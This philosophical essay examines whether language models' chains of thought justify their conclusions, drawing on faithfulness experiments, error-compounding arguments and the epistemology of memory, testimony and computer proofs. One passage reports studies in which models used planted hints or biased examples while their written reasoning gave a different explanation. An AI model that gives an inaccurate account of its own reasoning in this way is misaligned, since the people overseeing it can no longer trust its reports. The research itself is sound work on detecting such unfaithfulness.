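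Models come closer to human memory when they summarise their earlier text. A summary, like a person's memory, can preserve a result while losing the reasons for it and one of its conditions. But a person's memory of a proof changes without her noticing, and she has no copy of the original memory to compare it with. A model's text changes at a definite moment, when software replaces one passage with another. If the software saves the old passage first, someone can still check the summary against it.

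## Whether later steps rest on earlier ones

A model can have Euclid's lemma in its context, word for word, and still write line 6 for some other reason. People can do the same. Suppose Clara has learned Euclid's proof for an exam and can explain every line, but believes that there are infinitely many primes only because her horoscope said so. The proof gives her belief no warrant, because it isn't why she holds it. A lemma can pass its warrant to a conclusion only if the thinker accepts the conclusion because of the lemma. When Burge argues that a prover can reuse a lemma with its warrant intact, he assumes that she does use it.

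### Having a reason and believing for a reason

Philosophers use the term "basing relation" for the relation between a belief and the reason for which someone holds it. *Recent Work On The Basing Relation* (Korcz, 1997) uses this relation to distinguish justified belief from merely justifiable belief. If Clara has good enough reasons for a belief but has not based it on them, her belief is merely justifiable.

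According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, the most common account is causal: a person bases a belief on a reason only if the reason brings the belief about, and does so in the right sort of way. In an example from Alvin Plantinga, a man sees Sylvia, gets rattled, spills his tea and scalds his leg. His belief that he sees Sylvia helps to cause his belief that his leg hurts, but it is not his reason for thinking so.

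Kevin McCain tries to exclude such cases by requiring a direct cause. He defines causes by intervention, so that, roughly, one thing causes another if changing the first would change the second in a regular way. On his account, a prover may base line 8 on line 7 without basing it on the lemma, even though line 8 depends on the lemma through the lines between. *Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy, 2017) lists other accounts. In one, the test is whether the person would revise or give up the belief if she lost the reason. In another, it is what she would say if asked for her reasons.

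If language models have no beliefs, nothing they write rests on a reason in the full sense. But we can still ask whether changing the lemma would change line 6. Even if it would, this might be only because the lemma contains the word "prime", for example, which makes the model more likely to write about primes. To rule this out, an experimenter can change what the lemma says, which should change the later lines that use it, and separately reword the lemma without changing its meaning, which should not. A line that passes both tests responds to what the lemma says, and this seems to me the closest thing to resting on a reason that an experiment on a model can show.

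### Early experiments on short chains

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, made both kinds of change, among others, to chains of thought from a model with 175 billion weights. They did four things:

- They cut the chain off after each sentence and asked for the answer at once.
- They put a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there.
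- They reworded the beginning of the chain and let the model continue.
- They replaced the whole chain with dots, which gave the model extra tokens to compute with but no content.

In one algebra problem, 30 percent of a population own a television, and 24 percent of those owners have at least four. The right answer is 24 percent of 30 percent, or 7.2 percent. When the experimenters changed 24 to 20 in the chain of thought, the model used the altered figure in its later steps and calculated 6 percent. This was not among the options, so it chose 4.67 percent.

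The model depended on its chain more for some questions than for others. Across eight sets of multiple-choice questions, the chain changed its answer more than 60 percent of the time in algebra but less than 10 percent of the time in three sets of school science questions. Without a chain, the model answered only 28 percent of the algebra questions correctly, compared with at least 82 percent in each science set. Rewording the chain made little difference to accuracy on almost all the sets, and using dots in place of a chain brought no improvement. These results suggest that the content of the chain matters, at least for the algebra questions.

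A chain can also influence the answer without improving it. Answers to a set of logic questions depended on the chain more than answers to any other set except algebra did, but accuracy rose only from 42 to 43 percent.

### Where the answer stops changing

The chains in those experiments averaged four sentences. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) studied longer chains from three recent open models: gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and a 26-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4. The models worked on mathematics problems, logic puzzles and graduate-level science questions. After each sentence in a chain, the researchers made the model answer and recorded its confidence.

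Confidence usually rose in one jump rather than gradually. For gpt-oss-20b on 500 competition problems, the largest rise after a single sentence was typically 4.6 times the next largest. Scalena and colleagues call the sentence that produces this rise the commitment boundary. After it, the answer hardly changes, although the model often writes out doubts and checks. The boundary often came 13 to 23 percent of the way through Gemma's chains, and it came 43 to 68 percent of the way through gpt-oss-20b's.

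They then changed some numbers in gpt-oss-20b's chains of thought on problems from the 2025 AIME and had the model answer again. The table shows how often it kept its original answer.

| Share of numbers altered | Altered up to the boundary, later text removed | Altered after the boundary, earlier text intact |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 61 percent | 95 percent |
| 50 percent | 27 percent | 72 percent |

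When Scalena and colleagues altered half the numbers after the boundary, more than a quarter of the answers changed (the last figure in the table). Later text can therefore affect the answer, at least when that text is wrong. This is hard to reconcile with their description of the later text as epiphenomenal, meaning that it accompanies the answer but has little or no effect on it.

A stable answer also doesn't show that the later checking is useless. A mathematician who confirms a result by a second method keeps her answer, but she would have changed it if the methods had disagreed. When a check does overturn an answer, Scalena and colleagues count the abandoned answer as an intermediate guess, and the boundary normally comes later. So most of the checks after the boundary found nothing wrong. Scalena and colleagues warn against concluding that the later text has no function.

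### Sentences that change the direction of a chain

Making a model answer early can also hide the importance of a step whose effect comes later. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar et al., 2025) gives the example of a model working out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first calculates that five digits of four bits each make 20 bits. In its thirteenth sentence it switches to a new plan, which is to convert the number to decimal. The conversion gives 419,430, which has 19 binary digits, and the model later identifies the error in its first count, which included a leading zero. If made to answer right after the thirteenth sentence, the model still gets it wrong because it has not yet done the conversion.

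Bogdan and colleagues measured how much each sentence in a chain of thought affected the final answer. They used 20 chains, averaging 144 sentences, that a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 wrote for ten hard mathematics problems. For each sentence, they had the model finish the chain 100 times with the sentence kept and 100 times starting just before it. They discarded continuations in the second group that began with a sentence of similar meaning to the original, then compared the two groups' final answers. Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step changed the answers most. Calculations changed them less, though they were the most common kind of sentence.

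The calculations may still be needed. Replacing a sentence that contains a calculation changes little if the model would do the same calculation anyway. Likewise, if someone removed Euclid's lemma and the model proved it again two lines later, this method would rate the lemma as unimportant even though line 6 uses it.

To trace individual connections, Bogdan and colleagues also blocked all attention to one sentence at a time and measured how this changed the probabilities of the words in each later sentence. In the binary example, blocking the sentence that gives 419,430 strongly affected the later sentences that check and confirm this number. This is the most direct evidence here that a later step uses an earlier one. But the blocking results had an average correlation of only 0.20 with the results of generating new continuations, and blocking attention creates a condition that the model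 was never trained on.

### Search records from the wrong maze

A model may also need its intermediate text without using what that text means to a reader. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes. One group trained on the solutions alone. A second group also trained on records of how a standard search program had explored each maze, and wrote such a record before giving a path. A third group trained on solutions and records too, but each record came from a different maze than the solution it was paired with.

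The models trained on solutions alone found a valid path in 10 percent of mazes of the kind they had trained on. Those trained with the correct records succeeded 79.9 percent of the time, and those trained with records from the wrong mazes succeeded 83.3 percent of the time. In a second version of the experiment, with cave-like mazes, the wrong records led to much higher accuracy than the correct ones, 89.1 against 56.2 percent. When Valmeekam and colleagues swapped only some of the records, accuracy fell at first and then recovered as the share of swapped records grew. They conclude that the records help because they are consistent, whether or not they match the maze.

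This is strong evidence that text can improve an answer without being a relevant argument for it. It is weaker evidence about the models that learned from correct records, because they may have used the records as intended. Testing this would require altering a record and checking whether the path changed. But even these models sometimes wrote an invalid record followed by a valid path. In a test with mazes harder than those in training, nearly half of the valid paths followed an invalid record.

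### Leaving out a reason and giving an idle one

Levy and colleagues distinguish text that omits something that influenced the answer from text whose content the model doesn't use. For example, a program could print only every second Catalan number and recalculate the ones it skipped. The printout would be incomplete, but the program would still need every number in it.

Many studies of chains of thought look for omissions. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints about the answer into questions and found that models often used a hint without mentioning it. Lanham and colleagues describe earlier work by Turpin and colleagues in which biased examples in the prompt swayed the answer while the chain gave a different explanation.

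Despite these results, the written steps may still have had an effect, since a hint could suggest a line of reasoning that then leads to the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) tests this by taking questions where the chain does not mention the hint and replacing the chain with three dots. If the answer changes, the chain was influencing it.

In a demonstration, an idle step, one that doesn't affect later steps, is a more serious fault than an unmentioned influence. A prover may look for a proof because a friend told her the theorem was true, and her proof is no worse for not mentioning him. But if she would have written line 6 whatever the lemma said, the lemma does not justify her acceptance of line 6.

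### Tasks that need written steps

Lanham and colleagues found that models depended on their chains more when they had more numbers to add, and that larger models depended on them less. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They trained small networks called probes to predict a model's final answer from its internal calculations, and used another language model to read the chain and identify when the chain reached an answer. On exam questions that mostly test recall, the probes could often predict the answer from the start, long before the reader found one in the chain. On graduate-level science questions, the probes began near chance and their accuracy rose at a rate closer to the reader's, especially for DeepSeek-R1.

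Scalena and colleagues instead found that the position of the commitment boundary depends more on the model than on the difficulty of the task. The two findings may be compatible, because Scalena and colleagues left out every chain where the model could answer correctly without the chain, which excluded most of the easy cases.

Some tasks are impossible without written steps because a model's layers limit what it can do in one pass. Pan and colleagues give the example of determining whether a long row of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s, which a model can do by writing down a running tally. A long, unfamiliar proof probably requires written steps too, so there is good reason to expect some of them to matter. But the maze experiments show that text can be necessary in practice even when its meaning isn't what helps the model.

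Proofs also differ from all these tasks because the request usually states the conclusion. A model asked to prove that there are infinitely many primes can give that "answer" before it has written anything, so we learn nothing from a stable answer. The experimenter has to look at the individual lines instead. She could weaken Euclid's lemma to cover only odd numbers greater than 1. The lemma is still true, but it no longer covers *N* + 1 when that number is even. A model that uses the lemma should treat that case separately, by noting that 2 divides *N* + 1. If it writes line 6 as before, it is probably following the familiar proof rather than using the weakened lemma. An unpublished theorem would make a better test.

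### People who give the wrong reasons

People also give unreliable accounts of why they chose or believed something. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. None mentioned the pair's position, and when asked, nearly all denied that it had mattered. Their explanations therefore left out an actual influence and gave a reason that played no part in the choice, since any difference in quality they cited could not have been real.

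The stocking experiment is a reason not to treat a person's own account of what her belief rests on as conclusive. However, choosing stockings is not much like following a proof, where a person can attend to why each line follows.

Mathematicians often believe a theorem before they can prove it. In *The Method*, Archimedes explains that he discovered some theorems by imagining figures balanced on a lever, and proved them by geometry afterwards. The written proofs therefore do not show how he came to believe the theorems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a reason can sustain a belief it did not produce, so his belief could still rest on the proofs.

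The philosopher Keith Lehrer described a harder case. A superstitious lawyer believes that his client is innocent of a murder because the cards say so. He then finds a complicated proof of this and sees that it is sound. But he badly wants to think that the murderer has been caught, and only his faith in the cards is strong enough to keep him convinced of his client's innocence. Lehrer thought that the proof could still give him knowledge. Alvin Goldman disagreed because the lawyer's belief depends only on the cards, and I think Goldman is right. Clara's case is similar, because her horoscope would keep her convinced even if Euclid's proof turned out to be wrong.

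A mathematician can ask herself what she would do if she found a mistake in line 300 of her proof. Her belief probably rests on the proof if she would go back to calling the theorem a conjecture, and at least partly on something else if she would stay just as sure. She may predict her reaction wrongly, but if a referee reports a real mistake, she will see how she actually reacts.

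## Whether error grows with the length of a chain

A longer proof has more places where a referee might find a mistake. In a debate at New York University in March 2023, the computer scientist Yann LeCun argued from this that language models that write one token after another are "doomed". His argument uses the same arithmetic that gave the fallible prover a 0.37 chance of completing a thousand-step proof without a mistake.

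### LeCun's formula

In the slides for a later lecture, *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), *e* is the probability that a token takes the text outside the set of correct answers. An answer of *n* tokens is then correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − *e*)ⁿ.

This approaches zero as *n* grows, however small *e* is. LeCun called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". *Summary of Yann LeCun's talk at Northeastern* (2023), a listener's notes on another of his talks, suggests that adding a planner or a chain of thought could solve it. But LeCun was still presenting the formula in September 2025, now with the words "assuming independence of errors", according to the trade site PPC Land.

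Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and lists three assumptions behind it:

- The error rate is the same at every position in the text.
- Errors are independent, so one mistake makes the next neither more nor less likely.
- Errors are unrecoverable, so text that has gone wrong stays wrong.

Whether errors are recoverable is partly a matter of definition. LeCun pictures the correct answers as a small tree inside the larger tree of everything the model could write. Suppose a model writes "so *N* + 1 is prime" and later withdraws the line. If its final answer is correct, the line never took it out of the smaller tree. If only leaving the smaller tree counts as an error, then no error is recoverable, and *e* is the rate of mistakes that the model never corrects, which can't be found just by counting wrong lines.

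### How much depends on the error rate

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around and ask how many steps a model can complete with a given probability *s*. They call this number the horizon. If each step is right with probability *p* and the model never corrects itself, then *p*ᴴ = *s*, so

*H*ₛ = ln *s* / ln *p*.

| Accuracy per step | Length completed half the time | Length completed 80 percent of the time | Length completed 99 percent of the time |
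|---|---|---|---|
| 99 percent | 69 steps | 22 steps | 1 step |
| 99.9 percent | 693 steps | 223 steps | 10 steps |
| 99.99 percent | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps | 100 steps |

People have drawn opposite conclusions from this. A commenter quoted in the forum post *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* complains that halving the error rate, an outstanding achievement, would merely double the length of a coherent text. Sinha and colleagues point out that raising accuracy per step from 99.9 to 99.95 percent hardly shows in a test of single steps but doubles the length of the tasks a model can complete.

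The formula doesn't include a value for *e*, so it can't be used alone to predict the length at which a model will fail. At an error rate of 1 percent per token, half of all answers would go wrong within 70 tokens, and Euclid's proof takes a few hundred. But in the experiment by Lei and colleagues, Qwen3-8B assigned the correct answer an average probability of about 0.51 after chains of nearly 17,000 tokens. If every error ruined the answer and the error rate were constant, that would mean roughly one error in 25,000 tokens. The model probably makes mistakes far more often and recovers from most of them.

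### Steps that matter more than others

Error may also depend on the number of key tokens rather than the total number of tokens. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) distinguishes key tokens, such as factual claims and logical operators, from tokens that grammar or the surrounding text largely determines, and hypothesizes that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text. Suppose a text gains one key token each time its length doubles, the model gets each key token wrong 2 percent of the time, and the other tokens are always correct. A text of a thousand tokens then has about ten key tokens and is correct with probability 0.82, while a text of a million tokens has about twenty and is correct with probability 0.67.

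This is plausible for an essay that spends many words on a few decisions, but less so for a proof, in which every inference has to be right. A thousand-step proof has at least a thousand places where a mistake would matter, though still far fewer such places than tokens.

More steps can also make each step easier. Lei and colleagues adapt a model in which a chain of *N* steps succeeds, apart from a constant factor, with probability

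[(1 − *σ*)(1 − *T*/(*NM*))]ᴺ,

where *σ* is the chance of choosing the wrong next sub-question, *T* is the difficulty of the problem and *M* is the model's ability. Dividing the problem among more steps reduces the second source of error at each step but gives the first more chances to occur. With *σ* = 0.01 and *T*/*M* = 0.5, the probability is 0.50 for one step, 0.56 for four, 0.49 for twenty and 0.22 for a hundred. Lei and colleagues found a similar rise and fall on programming problems, where the average accuracy of three models with around 30 billion weights peaked at about 15,000 tokens. They attribute much of the later decline to fading attention to earlier results.

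### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested the assumptions on a task that requires no planning. A model receives a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. At each turn it gets one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. Most of the models made almost no mistakes on the first turn. But when Qwen3-32B, the best of them, had to answer without writing out any reasoning, the share of its runs with every total correct fell below half within 15 turns.

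The error rate per turn rose as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones and varied the share that were wrong. Even when all the earlier answers were right, accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start, which they attributed to the length of the context. When more of the earlier answers were wrong, accuracy was lower still. Models with over 200 billion weights were nearly perfect at turn 100 when all the earlier answers were right, but they too did worse when some were wrong.

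So the errors were not independent either. A likely explanation is that these models learned to continue text in the same pattern, so after a record full of wrong sums they tend to write another. The forum post gives a similar example from chess, in which a model writes that the queen has been captured when it hasn't, and then analyzes a position that doesn't exist.

Both departures from LeCun's assumptions make long chains less reliable than his formula predicts from the accuracy of the first step. But the effect of earlier mistakes disappeared in versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this is because the training rewards success at the task rather than a likely continuation, and because the model handles each new turn without access to its earlier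 reasoning. They noticed that the written reasoning did not refer to the earlier answers.

Sinha and colleagues count a turn as correct if the change from the previous total is right, even if that total was wrong, so a model that correctly adds 12 to a wrong total is marked correct. Reasoning stopped old mistakes from causing new ones, but the test does not show that it repaired the old ones. Similarly, a prover can reason perfectly from a false lemma without correcting the lemma.

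Reasoning also let models do much more in one turn. Without it, even very large models could not reliably add more than about six numbers at once. With it, and with at least 80 percent accuracy, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers, Claude 4 Sonnet could add 432, and Gemini 2.5 Pro could add 120. If GPT-5 never corrected itself, it could have made no more than about one mistake per 9,750 additions to reach that accuracy. These models date from 2025, and Sinha and colleagues present their results as observations about current models, not as limits of the transformer.

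### A million moves without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) uses a puzzle called the Towers of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1). At an accuracy of 99.9 percent per move, the chance of getting them all right in a single attempt is effectively zero.

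Their system, MAKER, calls GPT-4.1 mini afresh for each move instead of having a model write out the whole solution. Each call includes only the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and the model returns a move and the resulting position. MAKER repeats the call several times for each move and accepts an answer once it is three votes ahead of every other. It discards answers that are very long or badly formatted, since these are often wrong.

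Suppose that each answer is right with probability *p* and, as the worst case, that all the wrong answers agree. An answer that must lead by *k* votes is then right with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ).

With *p* = 0.999, requiring a lead of two votes gives a 0.35 chance of getting all of a million moves right, and requiring a lead of three gives a 0.999 chance. The lead needed for a given chance of success grows with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a longer task needs only slightly more voting at each step. In the experiment, every move was correct.

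This result refutes the claim that nothing built from such a model can complete a very long task. Its relevance to proofs is more limited, because Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, while a prover usually has to find the steps as well as carry them out. A position of the disks also contains everything needed for the next move, whereas line 900 of a proof may need a lemma from line 4.

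Voting also requires that wrong answers rarely coincide, because if most attempts at an inference contain the same fallacy, the vote will select it. When Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on the same 10,000 moves, it got no move wrong both times. But in the full task, one move took 18 rounds of voting, and if they had not discarded suspect answers, two wrong votes on the same move would have been more common than if errors were independent.

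Sinha and colleagues found that voting helped only marginally in their task. One likely reason is that all the votes at a given turn came from a model given the same history, including its mistakes. MAKER instead gives each call a single accepted position and none of the earlier answers.

### Deeper proofs

In *Boule or Baguette*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) generated over 23 million statements in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if", each with a proof or refutation. They trained some models to write out the proof before classifying a statement as true or false, and others to answer at once. They trained all the models on statements with proofs up to the median length, then tested them on statements that needed longer proofs.

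Writing the proof usually helped when the statements were varied and the proofs fairly short, but it hurt when the statements were alike and the proofs long. One set of similar statements used a version of the pigeonhole principle, which says that if there are more pigeons than holes, some hole contains at least two pigeons. Its proof in propositional logic can be enormously long. On this set, a 7-billion-parameter model that answered immediately scored up to 50 percentage points higher than one that wrote out the proof.

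Compounding error does not seem to explain this, because Tong and colleagues found that the models that wrote proofs generally made fewer ordinary mistakes about truth and falsity. They often failed to finish, however, which was a serious problem. A model that never reaches a verdict fails the test without asserting anything false, and LeCun's formula does not distinguish this failure from a wrong answer.

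The comparison also covers only verdicts. A model that says "true" without a proof hasn't proved the statement, and it may have learned a shortcut that works on this set of statements. Tong and colleagues checked the steps written by the other models and found that some correct verdicts came with incorrect proofs. They trained the models to copy proofs from a fixed search procedure, so the results may not carry over to models that learn to reason at length through trial and reward.

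### A constant rate of failure

One can apply LeCun's assumptions to whole tasks instead of tokens. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord considered a model of AI performance with a constant hazard, meaning that a system that has not yet failed is always equally likely to fail in the next minute. Whatever the hazard, the model predicts that tasks the system completes 80 percent of the time should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32, times as long as those it completes half the time.

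METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates such horizons for software tasks, measuring each task by how long it takes a skilled person. Two of these estimates could be evidence against a constant hazard but could hardly establish one. If the hazard rose in proportion to the time already spent, for example because mistakes led to more mistakes, the ratio would be 0.57. If the hazard fell over time, the ratio would be below 0.32.

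However, a low ratio would not show that the hazard falls within a task, because real collections mix easier and harder tasks. Suppose that a system errs on 1 percent of steps in half of its tasks and on 0.1 percent in the other half, and never recovers from an error. It completes 80 percent of 44-step tasks and 50 percent of 180-step tasks, a ratio of 0.24. The hazard in each task is constant, but the ratio is low because most of the early failures come from the harder half.

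If the true 80 percent horizon could be half or twice the estimate, an observed ratio of 0.32 could reflect a true ratio anywhere from 0.16 to 0.64, so the hazard could be either falling or rising. To tell which, researchers would need many attempts at tasks of similar difficulty and a record of when each attempt first went wrong.

### Rechecking, second routes and repairs

Miranda proposes comparing LeCun's formula with a model that allows recovery by fitting both to data on how success varies with length. In the second model, at each step, a chain that is on track goes off it with probability *e*, and a chain that is off track returns with probability *r*. In the long run, the chain is on track with probability *r*/(*e* + *r*). If *e* is 0.01 and *r* is 0.1, this probability is 0.91 after a thousand steps, whereas LeCun's formula gives less than 0.0001.

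Rechecking achieves this only if every mistake has some chance of being caught. If a prover makes one mistake in 1,000 steps, she has a 50 percent chance of a faultless proof at 693 steps. If her checks always miss the same tenth of her mistakes, checking raises that length to 6,931 steps, but her chance of a faultless proof still falls exponentially with length.

Models are not always good at checking themselves. Sinha and colleagues told models to verify their previous total before each new addition. This helped some Gemma models at first, but the checks used up the context and accuracy later collapsed. Qwen3's reasoning models gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while verifying.

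Deriving a result a second way can help where rereading does not. If two different calculations both give 30,031, it is unlikely that both went wrong and still produced the same number. Agreement between two proofs of a theorem is less reassuring, because both provers knew the conclusion from the start. But one sound proof is enough to establish the theorem. If each proof has a 0.37 chance of being faultless and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one is faultless is 0.60.

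Many mistakes in proofs are also easy to fix. The prover who misremembers Euclid's lemma can restore the words "greater than 1" and keep everything after it. Other mistakes are harder to fix, such as the false claim about remainders in the proof that all of Inglis and Alcock's mathematicians rejected. Someone might use that claim to prove that infinitely many primes leave remainder 1 when divided by 4. The theorem is true, but to repair the proof she has to start from a different number and change the later lines to match.

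A formal proof-checker, which tests each line against fixed rules, lets a model find a bad step and try again before building on it. Without one, a mistake in a chain of thought stays in the context. Sinha and colleagues improved accuracy on a running-total task by letting models see only the most recent turns, which works because the model needs only the latest total. In a proof, removing old lines to get rid of a mistake may also remove a lemma that the model still needs.

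A mathematician may forget a false start, and if she crosses out a line on paper, she can see that she rejected it. A model can tell which lines it has rejected only from the wording in its context. If it corrects the lemma at line 500 but leaves lines 100 to 499 unchanged, its context contains the correction and four hundred lines that may depend on the old version, with no mark to show which of them are still valid.

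## Whether warrant can pass from one reasoner to another

Ada proved Euclid's lemma and sent Ben only the statement, which he used to derive the theorem. If Ada's proof gives Ben warrant for the lemma, then warrant has passed along a chain of steps taken by two people. Warrant could pass through a language model's proof in the same way, even if each forward pass counted as a separate reasoner. So showing that the later lines of a proof inherit warrant from the earlier ones does not show that a single thinker wrote them all.

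### Burge's parallel between memory and testimony

Philosophers use "testimony" for anything one person tells another, in speech or writing. In *Content Preservation*, Burge argued that a person may accept what she is told, other things being equal, much as she may rely on what she remembers. He calls this the Acceptance Principle. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, he argues that speech and writing are signs of thought, that thought is a sign of a rational source, and that people can rely on rational sources to present the truth. On this view, Ben doesn't need evidence that Ada is honest and competent to believe her, although evidence that she isn't would defeat his warrant.

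In 1993, Burge also held that a priori warrant can pass from speaker to hearer. Malmgren (2006) describes the parallel with memory. If all goes well, a hearer has a priori warrant for a belief when the speaker does, just as a person's later self does through memory. Graham (2018), in *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori*, gives two examples. Sally knows a priori that 65,537 is prime and tells Rick, who on this view then knows it a priori too. He has not seen a proof, but Sally's proof is part of the route by which he reaches the truth. Steve tells Rachel that housecats are smaller than koalas, and her knowledge is empirical because his is.

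Rick also has to hear Sally, which looks like reliance on experience. Burge replied that hearing may only let Rick understand her, without adding support for his belief, just as memory makes a long deduction possible without adding support for its conclusion. He imagined creatures whose assertions travel from one brain to another without passing through the senses. These creatures could still learn from each other, so he thought perception might not be essential to our warrant either.

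### Objections to the parallel

In the first half of *Testimony, Memory and the Limits of the A Priori*, Christensen and Kornblith reject the comparison between a colleague's word and a diagram. By their hallucination test, a diagram only helps a person follow a proof, but a colleague's word is part of her reason for believing the result. If the thought that there is a stop sign on the corner just popped into her head, she would have no reason to believe it. If Mary tells her about the sign, she has a reason, but she knows about it only through hearing Mary say so.

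They then compare asking Mary the time with looking at a clock. Both give a person the time through a conventional sign, and the person doesn't consciously infer it from premises about reliability in either case. If what the person learns from Mary is a priori, what the person learns from the clock should be too, and perhaps also what a biologist learns about a virus from an electron microscope. In 1997, Burge answered that minds are different, because an assertion is a sign that someone has reasons for it. This may explain why people are entitled to trust each other more readily than they trust an unfamiliar instrument, but they still have to hear or read the assertion.

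Anne Bezuidenhout's *Is verbal communication a purely preservative process?* examines Burge's claim that communication merely preserves beliefs. According to Graham, her discussion raises the problem that the conventional meaning of a sentence often leaves open what the speaker means. Suppose Ada writes "every number has a prime divisor", using "number" to exclude 1, as Greek mathematicians usually did. Ben has to use what he knows about Ada and her subject to work out that she is right. In doing so, he partly reconstructs the lemma, as people do with their own memories.

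A further objection, from Casullo's *Testimony and Apriori Knowledge* (2007), is that the analogy with memory creates a tension in Burge's own theory between his accounts of a priori warrant and a priori knowledge from testimony. Casullo proposes dropping the analogy. On Burge's early view, Rachel's own warrant for believing Steve is a priori, because it comes from understanding him and from the Acceptance Principle, but her knowledge is empirical, because it also depends on Steve's warrant. Memory within one person doesn't produce this difference between warrant and knowledge, because it adds no warrant of its own.

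By 2011, Burge had given up the claim that testimony can provide a priori warrant, though he kept the Acceptance Principle. As Graham explains, Burge came to see good perception as part of the ability to understand others. A student can misread a diagram and still grasp a truth of geometry, but if Ben misreads Ada's message, he has not learned what she meant to tell him. The possibility of creatures who communicate without senses shows only that other minds might not need perception. Burge now calls our warrant from testimony "empirical, but barely empirical".

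The critics were therefore right that testimony is not a priori, but their objections don't show that it gives no warrant. Ben may have warrant for the theorem, supported by Ada's proof, even if part of that warrant is empirical, and the comparison with language models requires no more than this. Burge distinguishes Ben's position from Ada's because she can rely on a lemma she remembers as her own, while he relies on being told. But line 6 would read the same in either case, so the text of a proof does not show which kind of reliance produced it.

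### The four-colour theorem

Since the 1970s, mathematicians have also had to decide whether they can take a computer's word. The four-colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that countries with a common border have different colours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976, in roughly these steps:

1. Suppose that some map needs five colours, and take the smallest such map.
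2. This map must contain at least one arrangement of countries, called a configuration, from a certain long list.
3. Every configuration on the list is reducible. This means that if a map contains it, one can replace the map with a smaller one, and from any four-colouring of the smaller map obtain a four-colouring of the original.
4. The smaller map needs only four colours, because the original was the smallest that needs five. So the original needs only four as well, which contradicts step 1.

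Step 3 took a computer over a month. Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, give the number of configurations as 1,834 and simplify the task to checking that each can be coloured with four colours. Paulson (2023), in *When is a computer proof a proof?*, gives 1,936. He adds that people also had to examine about ten thousand cases by hand, and that Appel's 13-year-old daughter did much of this. Mathematicians worried about errors in the program, but nobody seemed to worry about errors in her work.

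No one has yet found a proof of the theorem that people can check without a computer. In 1979, the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that mathematicians therefore know it only by experience. As Duede and Davey reconstruct his argument, it relies on the premise that carefully written programs reliably produce true claims, which is a claim about equipment. According to a passage quoted in the slides *Computers, mathematical proof, and the nature of the human mind*, our knowledge of the theorem "must be qualified by the uncertainty of our instruments". Chisholm made the same kind of argument about long deductions, with memory in place of the computer. Others, including Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker, held that mathematics had always been partly empirical, so the computer had changed nothing fundamental.

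Burge answered Tymoczko in 1998 much as he had answered Chisholm. He held that "resources for rationality are, other things equal, to be believed", and that a computer can be such a resource, as memory is. Duede and Davey, who agree with him, contrast these resources with a thermometer, which a person consults to learn something she could not learn by reasoning alone. On this account, Appel and Haken inferred the theorem from the reasoning that the program had carried out for them, not from a premise about computers. Evidence of a malfunction would have defeated their warrant, but they did not need to prove beforehand that no malfunction had occurred.

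The comparison with memory is weaker than this suggests. People rely on memory long before they think of testing it, whereas programmers test a program before they trust it. Duede and Davey reply that the tests show only that the machine can do our reasoning for us, and are not part of the support for the theorem. But nobody would have been entitled to rely on the program without the tests, so this entitlement depends on experience in a way that our entitlement to rely on memory does not.

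Burge's later change of mind also seems to affect his answer. A mathematician has to read the printout correctly to learn what the program found, just as Ben has to read Ada's message correctly. If that makes Ben's warrant barely empirical, it should make the mathematician's barely empirical too. Tymoczko would then be right that her warrant is partly empirical, but wrong that it rests on a premise about equipment.

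### Programs whose reasoning people can follow

Duede and Davey add a condition to Burge's answer. A program gives a priori warrant only if it is "mathematically transparent", meaning that it carries out our own reasoning in a way we understand. Appel and Haken could in principle have said at any moment which map the program was processing and what it was doing with that map. Following the philosopher Kathleen Creel, Duede and Davey distinguish two parts of transparency. People must know the procedure the program follows and be able to see how its code carries it out.

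A trained neural network meets neither requirement. Its programmers understand the training method, and anyone with access can read the weights, but nobody can say what rules the network follows. Duede and Davey imagine a network that has learned from examples to tell which maps can be coloured with four colours, and that has not yet been wrong. If it approves every map on Appel and Haken's list, mathematicians have strong inductive evidence, much as a thousand heads is evidence that a coin is biased. But they don't have a proof, because they don't know that the network did any reasoning they would accept.

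Burge describes a similar case, a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody else can follow. Others might reasonably believe her because she has so often been right, but Burge denies that they have the kind of a priori warrant that Appel and Haken had. Duede and Davey treat language models like the genius. When a model outputs only the claim that a theorem is true, its record is our only reason to believe the claim.

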